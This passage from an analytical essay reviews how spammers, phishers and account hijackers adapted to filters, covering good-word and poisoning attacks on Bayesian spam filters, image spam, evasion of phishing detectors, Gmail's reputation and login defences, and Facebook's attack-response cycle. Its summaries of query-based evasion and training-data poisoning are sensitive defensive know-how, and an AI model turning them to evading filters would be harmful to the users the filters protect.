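In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words are innocent. Lowd and Meek compared public collections of ordinary English with an archive of spam, and chose words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks, starting with a legitimate message and changing it one word at a time until it is blocked. Adding any innocent word to this barely blocked message should let it through again, so the spammer can test a whole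 dictionary one word at a time. A longer version also finds the strongest innocent words.

The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from word frequencies | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Testing, using the first words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
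| Testing, using the best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The figures for guessing overstate how well a spammer would probably do, because they come from the best of four collections of English. The best collection against one filter was the worst against the other, where it required 257 or 735 words, and a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which to choose. But the table may understate the danger in another way. Lowd and Meek let their filters block 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had labelled some of it wrongly. A real provider would want to block far less, and the filters were easier to beat when Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%.

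High volume helps the spammer because the effort of finding good words is fixed and can be spread over more messages. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million messages past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Personal filters make it much less attractive for spammers to search for words that get spam through. In an experiment described in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 spam messages with random words to one user of POPFile, a personal statistical filter. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming found a small set of words that got spam through, but only to that user. Reaching a million users this way would take ten billion test messages.

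Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence. Their active attacks got between 63% and nearly 100% of the previously blocked spam past the original filters. They then retrained the filters on a few thousand new messages, with the innocent words added to the spam, and the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test spam used the same word lists as the new training spam, so the experiment shows only that a list stops working after the filter has been retrained on it. A fresh list might still work. Lowd and Meek hoped that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. A spammer who sends more messages with the same list also gives the operator more examples to retrain on.

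### Poisoning the training mail

Frequent retraining also gives spammers a way to corrupt a filter, because they write some of its training examples. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter based partly on Graham's ideas. Their attacker needs to know only the language of the victim's mail, and never sees how the filter responds. The attacker sends messages that each contain about 90,000 common words taken from Usenet forums. When SpamBayes trains on these messages as spam, it learns to treat ordinary words as suspicious and starts filtering out legitimate mail. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues expected victims to respond by switching off the filter, which would let all the spam in.

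The attack messages were far longer than ordinary mail, so the attack was less subtle than its 1% share makes it sound. At 2% of messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter perform much worse. In a preliminary test, this defence discarded every attack message and no ordinary spam.

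The defence failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to hide one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, SpamBayes changed the target's classification in 60% of cases, though the researchers tested only 20 targets. This might be worthwhile for a dishonest contractor, but it is useless for selling pills to millions of strangers.

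Mass spammers probably had little reason to poison filters. If a large provider trained its filter on 100 million messages, poisoning 1% of them would take a million messages of 90,000 words each, and would also help every competing spammer. Graham-Cumming tried a method that needs much less text. It fills the filter's memory with meaningless one-word messages, so that each real spam word appears in a smaller share of spam. Sending 341,700 extra messages got 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, which is more than 3,000 extra messages for each success. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

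### Tricks in real mail

In practice, spammers used much simpler tricks. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, listed examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney", along with hidden HTML that broke up words. Spammers also scattered common English words and nonsense through their messages. These tricks required only a rough idea of how filters worked. Fawcett thought that spammers would eventually evade any new filter, but did not measure how often these tricks succeeded.

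Some of these tricks made spam easier for a statistical filter to catch. Graham pointed out in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that hardly any legitimate sender writes "v.ia.g.ra", so its fragments soon become strong evidence of spam. Adding random words got only 0.04% of Graham-Cumming's test messages past POPFile, and Lowd and Meek found that words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

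Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, but the same method failed against another filter, CRM-114. According to Graham-Cumming, critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, which most statistical filters use as evidence. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that random words defeated Bayesian filters, while one that sold a Bayesian filter denied it.

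Lowd and Meek's result is better evidence about whether spammers learned. By 2004, so many spammers were adding random words that these words had become a sign of spam in Hotmail users' mail. Many of them were evidently either copying a trick without checking whether it still worked on Hotmail or aiming at recipients with other filters. If most of them had been running anything like an active attack, they would have replaced the random words with better ones.

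### Image spam

Spammers had more success with image spam, which puts the advertisement in a picture and leaves a word filter little text to score. Some filters checked for copies of known spam pictures, but spammers defeated them by adding specks, changing colours or altering the margins of each copy, according to SC Media's *2 minutes on…New flood of spam*. Other filters used software to read text in pictures. Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images* reported that spam designed to defeat this software was common by December 2006.

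The security company IronPort found that image spam rose from 5% of all spam in October 2005 to 33% in January 2007 (iTnews, *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006*). Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimated that it peaked at nearly 52% that January. The companies must have measured different mail or counted differently, but the rise was clearly steep.

The decline was even faster. Symantec's figure for image spam fell to 37% in March, 27% in April, 16% in May and 8% by July, according to SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*. Spammers began linking to pictures hosted online and putting their advertisements in PDF files. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reported that PDF spam appeared in June and July and reached almost 20% of all spam, but fell below 1% by the end of August.

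A director at Marshal, another security company, told techpartner.news that better filters might have caused the decline in image spam, though Marshal sold filters and had an interest in saying so. Message size may also have mattered. Symantec figures in Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* show that most image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while by the following winter most spam was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. A spammer with limited bandwidth could send several text-only emails in place of each image, so images were worth sending only if they got through much more often.

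Image spam was probably the closest spammers came to a breakthrough against word filters in this period. IronPort's product manager said that more of it was evading traditional filters and that spammers "stick with what works". But nobody seems to have measured how much it sold, and any breakthrough lasted little more than a year. The total amount of spam did not fall as image spam declined, so spammers seem to have switched to other kinds. Symantec classified about 65% of email as spam in both May and July.

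These rapid changes suggest that at least some spammers had useful feedback. PDF spam came and went within about three months, and it is hard to explain why so much of it disappeared at once unless the senders noticed that it was no longer profitable. A few large senders may have sent most of it, so its disappearance is weak evidence of how quickly the average spammer learned.

### The feedback attackers had

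A spammer needs only a test account with the mail provider to mount an active attack on a shared filter. Spammers can also learn what gets through from web bugs and mail server error messages, although Graham-Cumming noted that providers can cut off both. So spammers who wanted feedback could get it, at least from large providers. But Lowd and Meek tested their own algorithm, and none of these researchers observed a spammer running such tests.

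The evidence is better for people who build phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses a literature review and three case studies to compare research on evading machine learning with what attackers do in practice. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would raise or lower a model's score, so an attacker who can compute it knows what to change. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals, but attackers without that access can estimate it by querying the model many times.

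One of the case studies used a commercial phishing detector that analyzes screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade it. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Phishers had used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades, and the pages showed no sign that anyone had computed a gradient to make them.

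Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule it out, because a picture isn't enough to show how its maker chose the changes. Their sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because nobody would have reviewed a page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

These phishers had poor feedback. To find out whether the detector had recognised a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Spammers on Facebook get even less feedback. Facebook checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before it examines the content of a post, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them.

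Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. After each attempt, contestants saw the exact probability that each detector assigned. Four teams got every page past every detector. Three of them needed between 320 and 608 queries, while the fourth used 9,982, probably with an automated program. The winning team of two made only 320 queries but took 42 days, while one person finished in 12 days with 608. So attackers can replace a good deal of expertise and time with automated attempts, as long as the detector keeps returning scores.

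Later papers have added little evidence about real attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to evade these detectors. It argues that the most practical attack is to make simple changes without knowing anything about the detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers might make random changes, test them and keep whichever works best. This method doesn't require access to the detector's internals, but like Lowd and Meek's active attacks, it does require finding out what the detector decided.

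## Gmail and commercial spammers, 2004 to 2013

Google launched Gmail, its free webmail service, in 2004. Gmail used the SpamAssassin filter at first, but Google's engineers soon decided it wasn't good enough and wrote their own. They could see what no spam archive records, such as which messages reached an inbox, whether recipients complained and what the senders tried next.

Much of what outsiders know about the following years comes from Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's anti-abuse team. He gave his account in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014), a post to a mailing list about encrypted messaging, some months after leaving Google. He was arguing that a good spam filter has to read everyone's mail, which end-to-end encryption would prevent, so he had reason to stress the advantages of a large central provider. He had also led some of the work himself.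 Papers by Gmail's engineers, slides from a talk he gave in 2012 and several outside price checks allow a partial test of his account.

### Scoring senders

Gmail's engineers used text patterns only as a last resort. One pattern blocked the mail of an Italian woman whose first name and surname, run together, contained "viagra".

The new filter relied mainly on reputation. Gmail gave each sender a score from 0 to 100. A sender with a score of 100 was perfectly good, while one with a score of 70 sent spam about 30% of the time. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes the method. Gmail scored domains, such as ebay.com, because a spammer can replace an IP address more easily than a domain.

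The filter first has to establish which domain sent a message, since anyone can type a false sender address. Some domain owners published a list of the machines allowed to send their mail (SPF), and some signed their messages cryptographically (DomainKeys). For other domains, Gmail guessed whether the sending machine belonged to the domain. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a mailing-list summary of Taylor's paper, reports that these methods identified the sender of 74% of legitimate mail but only about 40% of spam.

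Gmail then scored the domain using users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks and the filter's own verdicts on the domain's earlier messages. The score was a moving average, so old behaviour gradually counted for less. Most domains scored below 5 or above 80. In Metro's example, the filter treats mail from the low group as spam, delivers mail from the high group and passes everything in between to a statistical filter. *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, a blog post by Gmail's creator (Buchheit, 2007), gives eBay's score as 98.2.

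A filter that learns from its own classifications could reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly sends a shop's newsletter to the spam folder, the shop's score falls, and the next newsletter is even more likely to be filtered. Gmail therefore gave users' clicks much more weight than the filter's classifications. Taylor argued that a domain with a score of zero must really be sending spam, because users who disagreed would move its messages out of the spam folder. But Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledge in a later Google paper, *The War Against Spam*, that many users hardly ever look in their spam folders, which weakens this argument.

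### Why the filter has to see good mail

Suppose spammers put a link to a well-known newspaper in 10,000 messages to make them look respectable, and 990,000 ordinary messages contain the same link. A system that counts only the spam would give the link a score of 0, but one that counts all the mail would give it 99. Counting good mail also lets a score recover after a mistake. Most votes for good mail are implicit, because a user who reads a message without reporting it has in effect approved it.

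When a new kind of spam arrives and fewer than half of its recipients report it, implicit votes label most copies as legitimate mail in the training data. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose which unreported messages to trust. They also used methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

Spammers could also vote by opening many free Gmail accounts, sending spam to them and marking it as "not spam". Hearn says this happened. A provider that relies on its users' votes therefore has to stop spammers from opening accounts in bulk, even if nobody sends spam from those accounts.

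### One unchanged feature exposes the rest

Google extended reputation from domains to other features of a message, such as the sender's IP address and the websites the message linked to. A bad reputation spread from one feature to another. For example, if a message from an unknown address contained a link with a bad reputation, the address got a bad reputation too. Any new link in the next message from that address then got one as well.

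A spammer who wants a fresh start therefore has to change every feature at once. If a spammer manages to change each feature 95% of the time, the chance of changing all of them is about 36% with 20 features and about 8% with 50. These figures are illustrative and assume that mistakes are independent, but they show why Hearn thought it important to score many features. One oversight could ruin all the links and addresses the spammer had paid for in a campaign.

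Unlike SpamAssassin's developers, Google kept many of its filter's features secret, so a spammer learned only whether a message had arrived. Taylor and colleagues wrote that spammers regularly tested this. They also warned against sorting the spam folder from most to least suspicious. Sorting would help users find legitimate mail, but a spammer with a test account could use the order as a score, as the contestants did with the phishing detectors' probabilities.

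Hearn says that botnets sent the most spam and that it was also the easiest to filter. Anti-spam organisations had listed the address ranges of home Internet connections, which have no reason to send mail directly to other providers. A spammer who rents thousands of hijacked home computers also has little control over the details of each one, so some feature is likely to stay the same. By Hearn's account, the attackers who made the most attempts were not the ones who worried Gmail's engineers, and he spent very little time thinking about botnets.

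### The race over speed

When a message has no features with a known reputation, the filter has to let it through to collect evidence on whether such mail is spam. Some messages from every new campaign therefore reach users. The first version of Gmail's system calculated scores in large batches, so they lagged hours behind new mail. Taylor and colleagues observed that the source and content of a phishing campaign could change every hour, so by the time a score was ready, the spammer might no longer be using the link or address.

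Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let R be the number of messages a spammer delivers per minute, T the number of minutes before the scores catch up, v the average income per delivered message and c the cost of replacing the features that the filter has learned. The spammer makes a profit only if

R × T × v > c.

Suppose R is 10,000 messages a minute, a million delivered messages earn $10, and new features cost $5. If the scores take three hours to settle, the spammer delivers 1.8 million messages and earns $18. If they take three minutes, the spammer delivers 30,000 messages and earns 30 cents, less than the features cost. But a spammer who can send a hundred times faster earns $30 even in three minutes. This may be why Hearn thought that a filter whose scores took three minutes to settle would still lose. Google eventually replaced the batch system with one that updated scores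 continuously across data centres around the world.

The defender can also raise c by making links and accounts more expensive to replace, and much of the remaining fight was over these two costs.

### The fight over links

Spammers with something to sell can endlessly vary the wording of an offer, but they need a working link to get customers to the shop. Hearn describes how they tried to protect their links, and how each method failed or became more expensive.

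Spammers first used ordinary clickable links, and filters blocked any message that contained a known one. The spammers then broke the links up and asked readers to put them back together. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, so profits fell. This adaptation made the attack less effective, because more messages may have arrived but fewer of them led to a sale.

Spammers next bought or created randomly named domains in bulk, so they could abandon each one when its score fell. They preferred cheap or free domain endings. Some of these, such as .cc, were used for so much spam that their reputations collapsed, which presumably hurt legitimate sites with the same endings. Registrars also began to crack down, and spammers ran short of endings to abuse.

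Spammers responded by relying on the reputations of other people's websites. They opened blogs on Blogspot and LiveJournal that sent readers on to their shops, because filters couldn't block every link to sites where many ordinary people had blogs. Link shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one on the shortener's own domain, were just as useful. Hearn says that practically every link shortener immediately had to fight spammers for control of its reputation.

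Spammers also broke into websites and put their pages there. This worked less well because few people mention obscure websites in legitimate mail, so those sites had hardly any reputation for spammers to exploit. But the break-ins gave spammers many stolen passwords, which became important later.

Google and other large hosts then connected their spam filters to the services that hosted users' pages. When a page's reputation fell, the host deleted it automatically. The first systems were too slow, so Hearn built one that worked in real time. Deleting the page was a stronger response than filtering because it also disabled the link in spam already delivered to Gmail or any other email service.

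Spammers adapted, and some of them must have had decent feedback, since they kept moving to whatever filters still trusted. But Hearn doesn't date most of the steps or give sales figures. Borrowed reputations probably made spam more effective for a while, but the broken-up links did not, and bulk domains mainly added a cost. Facebook's engineers described a similar alternation of attack and response as a four-phase cycle.

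### The price of a fake account

Gmail was also a good place to send spam from. It didn't include the user's IP address in outgoing mail, and other providers couldn't block a sender as large as Google. Until 2006, new users needed an invitation. Within months of Google dropping this requirement, more than half of all mail leaving Gmail was spam, according to *Abuse at scale*, Hearn's (2012) slides for a conference of network operators.

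Google asked new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Spammers paid people about $1 per thousand to solve them. When Google offered Gmail to universities, one spammer discovered that its system treated any domain ending in .edu.tk as a university's, and made some up. Google closed this loophole and began to assess the risk of each new registration. It also required a working phone number from users who seemed suspicious, and sent browsers an encrypted program, different each time, that could recognise automated sign-ups.

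Specialist sellers advertised accounts openly, so their prices give an outside measure of how well this worked. Hearn says that Gmail accounts cost about $25 per thousand at first, and that Google roughly quadrupled the price. Hotmail accounts still cost about $10 per thousand in 2014.

Outsiders found similar prices. Kammerer (2012), in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, checked a shop Hearn had recommended and found Gmail accounts at $100 per thousand with phone verification and $95 without. An undated price list in Cloudmark's *The Cost of Beating Automated Turing Tests* also has Gmail accounts at $100 per thousand, and Hotmail and Yahoo accounts at $10. Hearn's 2012 slides list Gmail accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand, somewhat more than Kammerer found six months later.

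Kammerer concluded that spammers saw phone verification as a minor obstacle, since it added only 5% to the price of a Gmail account. That seems right, but Gmail accounts cost far more than Hotmail accounts with or without phone verification, so Google's other checks may have been the main obstacle. Spammers may also have paid more for Gmail accounts because other providers trusted mail from Gmail, which could have raised the price even if the accounts were no harder to open.

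*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, gives better evidence that prices depend on defences. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers bought thousands of phone-verified Google accounts and tracked the sellers' prices, most of them between $85 and $500 per thousand. The cheaper accounts fell in price by 30% to 40% after sellers found a way to get free Internet phone numbers. Solving one CAPTCHA gave them a number they could use for 25 accounts. In January, Google blocked these numbers and limited other Internet numbers to one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level.

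The sellers adapted again. When Thomas and colleagues bought more accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the phone company that had supplied 80% before, and some used numbers from Internet phone services that hadn't appeared until then. The change kept accounts available to spammers, but the price had not fallen again.

A fourfold rise in the price of accounts matters to a spammer who earns very little per message. Suppose Gmail closes each account after it has sent 100 spam messages. A million messages then require 10,000 accounts, which cost $250 at the old price and $1,000 at the new one. Hearn says in his slides that the higher price made bulk spam uneconomic. Whether it did depends on how much spammers earned from a million messages, which other researchers measured for pharmaceutical spam.

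Hearn thought it would be hard to push the price much higher, because at that level a spammer can buy SIM cards. This still seems true. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, phone verification for a fake account cost an average of $0.08 on Meta, $0.10 on X and $0.12 on Amazon, or $80 to $120 per thousand accounts for verification alone. Across platforms, the average was $0.10 for British numbers but $4.93 for Japanese ones, because SIM cards cost more in Japan and buyers must show photo identification.

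### From fake accounts to stolen ones

According to Hearn's slides, spammers largely stopped registering Gmail accounts in bulk in April 2010 and began breaking into other people's. They tried more than a million username and password pairs a day, and more than 100,000 of these worked. Many people use the same password on several sites, so a password stolen from a badly protected website often opened the same person's email.

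According to Hearn, Google had put so much pressure on spammers that their older methods no longer made money, and some of them switched to stealing accounts. If so, this is the strongest evidence from the history of spam that a good defence can push mass attackers towards more harmful methods. Stealing an account does more harm than creating a fake one because the owner may lose years of mail, and their friends may receive a plea for money that seems to come from someone they know.

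Stolen accounts were also better for sending spam. They had a good history, the spammer didn't have to register them, and each came with a list of people used to receiving mail from that address. Google's *An update on our war against account hijackers* (2013) says mail from a known contact was much more likely to get past a spam filter. One attacker tried to break into a million Google accounts every day for weeks, and one gang tried more than 100 accounts per second.

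Google responded by checking each login as well as each message. Its system used more than 120 variables, such as whether the user had suddenly appeared across an ocean. If a login looked suspicious, the user had to provide something a thief was unlikely to know, such as the account's phone number. Hearn put the false positive rate at 0.1%. Gmail handled 2,000 to 3,000 web logins per second, so if that rate applied to them, the system wrongly challenged roughly 170,000 to 260,000 logins a day. Most of those users could answer, but a reader who commented on Google's post had changed phone numbers and was locked out.

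Hijacking probably counts as a breakthrough that lasted about two years. The number of compromised accounts peaked in 2011, so the attackers held or improved their position for months after Google noticed them. By April 2012, Hearn's slides described web hijacking on Gmail as "largely wiped out", and Google declared victory in February 2013. Hearn later said the fight lasted about two and a half years. Hijacking was therefore much harder to stop than a trick in the text of a message, perhaps because Google had to build a login defence it had not needed before.

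Other providers had seen accounts hijacked earlier. *Ping* (Hickey, 2008), a message from the Canadian Internet provider Cogeco to other network operators, reports that criminals had been phishing customers' passwords since about July 2007 and using their accounts to send lottery scams. Virus Bulletin's *Hotmail, Yahoo!, Gmail users hacked, but how?* (December 2009) discusses a theft that apparently involved about 10,000 webmail accounts. So hijacking didn't begin as a response to Gmail's defences. More spammers may have adopted it because of those defences, a growing supply of stolen passwords, or both.

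It is also not certain that the same people switched methods, because Hearn doesn't say how Google linked the hijackers to the earlier bulk spammers. Google couldn't see spammers' finances, so Hearn's claim that the older methods had stopped making money is an inference from what spammers did.

### How complete the victory was

Google reported in a 2013 post that it had reduced the number of compromised accounts by 99.7% since the 2011 peak. This supports Hearn's account but isn't an independent check, because Hearn wrote the post. The post also doesn't explain how Google counted compromised accounts. The accompanying graph showed legitimate accounts that Google had blocked for sending spam, so it might have missed accounts that careful thieves used to email only a few people.

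*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied such thieves, "manual" hijackers who worked through stolen Google accounts by hand. It found nine cases a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013, including those that Google stopped before the hijacker had fully exploited the account. At that rate, about one account in 300 would be affected in a year. If 100,000 break-ins a day was the peak, a fall of 99.7% would leave 300 a day, whereas nine per million comes to 900 a day for every 100 million users. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and the victory of 2013 was mainly over automated hijacking.

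The manual hijackers attacked far fewer accounts per day but put much more work into each victim. They tried only about ten accounts from each IP address, which made them hard to distinguish from ordinary users. Once in an account, they spent an average of three minutes looking for bank details and other valuable material, and left if it didn't seem worth more time. Otherwise they stayed another 15 to 20 minutes, typically writing to the owner's friends with a story about being mugged abroad. Over the next 60 days, people in a victim's contact list were 36 times as likely to be hijacked as a random user.

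These hijackers learned from Google's responses. In October 2011, they deleted the victim's mail in 46% of the cases where they changed the password, apparently to stop the victim from warning friends. Google then let victims restore deleted mail, and by November 2012 the share had fallen to 1.6%. Over the same period, the share of cases where hijackers changed the account's recovery settings fell from 60% to 21%. In 2012, some hijackers locked victims out by turning on two-step login with their own phones, but gave this up when it didn't work.

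Bursztein and colleagues also briefly watched five hijackers, who all kept the same timetable. They started work at about the same hour every day, took a one-hour lunch break together and were mostly inactive at weekends. They also shared tools and phone numbers. This suggests that an organisation was learning what worked and telling its staff, which would explain how a tactic could almost vanish within a year. However, dropping a useless tactic doesn't make an attack more effective than it was before the defence improved. Bursztein and colleagues also had no data on the hijackers' income.

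The study has no evidence that the manual hijackers had ever been spammers, so it doesn't support treating manual hijacking as the last stage of a progression from botnets to fake accounts to automated break-ins to careful fraud. If some of them had been spammers, they had moved most of the way to targeted attacks, in which the number of staff limits the number of victims.

Some attackers went where the filters were weaker. Bursztein and colleagues examined 100 phishing forms that criminals had built with Google's form service. More than 99% of the email addresses that victims entered came from .edu domains, which mostly belong to American universities. This was probably because universities ran their own mail servers, with poorer filters than Gmail's. Hearn wrote that the spam war had been won "from Gmail's perspective", but Gmail's figures don't include attackers who switched to targeting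 universities.

### Email filtering in 2025 and 2026

In 2013 Google said that less than 1% of spam reached a Gmail inbox. It now claims, in *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways*, to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures are right and Google measured them the same way, the share that gets through has fallen at least severalfold, even though spammers have had more than a decade to adapt. But a provider can only count the spam it eventually recognises, so the true share that gets through is probably higher.

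Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If it misses even one spam message in a thousand, about 14 million a day still reach inboxes. Ramírez's *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (October 2026) reported that Gmail was blocking 100 million phishing attempts a day.

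Language models have helped defenders. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reported Google's claim that a model trained on spam, phishing and malware helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before and review a thousand times as many user reports each day. Google also said that 35% fewer scams reached inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. The drop in scams reaching inboxes is more informative than the rise in blocked spam, since a filter can block more spam just because spammers send more.

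The spam that is hardest to stop still depends on links. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested eleven filters for Virus Bulletin, a company that compares security products. Phishers sent believable invoices and bank notices from plausible or authenticated senders, and hid the harmful page behind redirects, browser checks and oddly written web addresses. An automated scanner that followed the link might see only a harmless page. In Hearn's account, spammers had to choose between a link that filters could read and one that customers couldn't use. A link that hides its destination this way partly avoids that choice, because the reader still only has to click.

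Strict filters also hurt legitimate senders. Validity, a company that helps businesses deliver their mail, found that the share of messages reaching the inbox at Gmail fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026 (reported in Alaa, 2026, *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*). By the third quarter, almost one message in five missed the inbox. Some of those may have been marketing that recipients didn't want, which Gmail would count as spam. But if the rest were wanted, a lot of legitimate mail missed the inbox, and Google's figure of 99.9% doesn't include that loss.

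## Facebook's response cycle and the theory of defenders that learn

An email spammer can reach only as many people as their own machines can send to, but a phishing attack on a social network can keep spreading, because each stolen account gives the phisher a new set of friends who trust its owner. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the system that Facebook's engineers built against such attacks, which was making 25 billion checks a day by March 2011. Its description of an attack's life cycle explains how a defender can make attacks unprofitable even if attackers eventually get around every filter.

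### Four phases of an attack

In the attack phase, the defender hasn't noticed the attack, and only the attacker's resources and some site-wide limits hold it back. The detect phase begins when the defender notices, but the attack still works while engineers train a model or collect the malicious links. In the defence phase, the response works, but the attacker doesn't know about it yet. The mutate phase begins when the attacker finds out and looks for a way around the response. If the attacker finds one, the cycle starts again.

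Stein and colleagues say that the attacker controls the attack and detect phases, and the defender controls the defence and mutate phases. The attacker does the mutating but earns nothing during that phase, so the defender wants it to last.

Suppose a full cycle takes 24 hours and the attack works for 12 of them. If the defender responds faster and makes the response harder to get around, the attack might work for only three hours out of 24. The attacker still changes method once a day, but must now cover a day's costs from three hours of income. A defender who counted only how often attackers adapted would see no difference, although the attacks have become much less effective.

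### Hiding the response and raising the cost of change

Facebook lengthened the defence phase by hiding its responses. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages in the account that sent them, but the intended victims couldn't. When attackers tested whether an attack still worked, the engineers also tried to give them misleading results. This disrupts the feedback that attackers learn from, but it probably gains hours rather than weeks, because a phisher who stops receiving passwords will eventually suspect something. A drawback is that users whom Facebook wrongly suspects may not find out that nobody is receiving their messages.

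To lengthen the mutate phase, the engineers chose features that were expensive for attackers to change, even if others were more accurate. Early phishers on Facebook sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends of each stolen account. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used spam reports, the odd formatting and the senders' IP addresses to detect the messages. New wording cost the phishers almost nothing. As Stein (2011) wrote in the slides *Protecting the Graph*, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" But to get new IP addresses, the phishers had to use botnets and networks of proxies, which are machines that relay traffic and hide where it comes from.

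A feature that is hard for attackers to fake eventually becomes easier to fake. Facebook's early phishing detectors also relied on whether an account's successive logins came from places far apart, and phishers learned to log in through proxies and botnets. Once they had these, they could use them against other checks too. Malware that ran on the victim's own computer also used the victim's IP address, so the address was useless as evidence. One such program, Koobface, got its victims to solve CAPTCHAs by warning them that the computer would otherwise shut down.

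An engineer on Facebook's response team wrote on the company's engineering blog that in 2011 attackers often reacted promptly to new protections, sometimes within hours. They also tended to attack on Friday nights, when few engineers were at work. One group had persuaded users to paste malicious code into their browsers by promising shocking videos or free airline tickets. After Facebook blocked most of this, the group switched to malicious browser extensions, which involved "a lot more friction" for the victim. The engineer doesn't give numbers, but Facebook seems to have pushed the attackers to a method that fewer people were likely to fall for, even though they evidently had good feedback and learned quickly.

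### The phishing attack of eight hours

Stein and colleagues also plot the number of messages per hour in one coordinated phishing attack. It began when a small set of accounts sent links to a phishing page. Some recipients entered their passwords, and the phisher used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and immediately began to respond. It then improved its response and returned the accounts to their owners, so the phisher could no longer send messages from them and the volume fell. The attack never exceeded 25,000 messages an hour.

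When an attack grows exponentially, it does the most damage in the last hours before detection. Suppose an attack sends 100 messages in its first hour and doubles its output every hour. It would send 25,500 messages in eight hours and 12,700 in seven, so detecting it an hour earlier would cut the total by about half. With a rented botnet that sends spam at a constant rate, detection after seven hours instead of eight would cut the total by only an eighth.

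Facebook could also limit the damage from messages it had already delivered. According to Stein's slides, it routed clicks on links through its own servers, so it could warn users or block a page if it later identified the link as malicious.

A single attack, chosen by the engineers who stopped it, can't show how long detection usually took. Stein and colleagues don't report whether the defender's phases grew longer over the years, or how much attackers earned. Their evidence better supports the claim that speed matters than the claim that Facebook was winning.

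### Why a worse filter today can be better

Stein and colleagues argue that a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rate applies to the affected users, the earlier filter makes 20 mistakes and the later one makes 1,000. The delay also exposes another 99,000 people to the attack. By tomorrow the attackers may have changed their method, which would make some of the data behind the later filter out of date.

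The comparison depends on the attack growing a hundredfold in a day and on Facebook applying the filter narrowly. About a fifth of the 25 billion daily actions were posts, messages and other "writes", so a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of these writes would make up to 100 million mistakes a day. Facebook therefore combined its models with rules that limited each one to a particular channel or kind of message. It could also exempt a small group of users from a response and compare them with everyone else. For example, it could check whether recipients in the exempt group actually rejected the friend requests that the filter had labelled as unwanted. If the filter blocked every suspicious request, no recipient would see one, and Facebook couldn't use their reactions to find the filter's mistakes.

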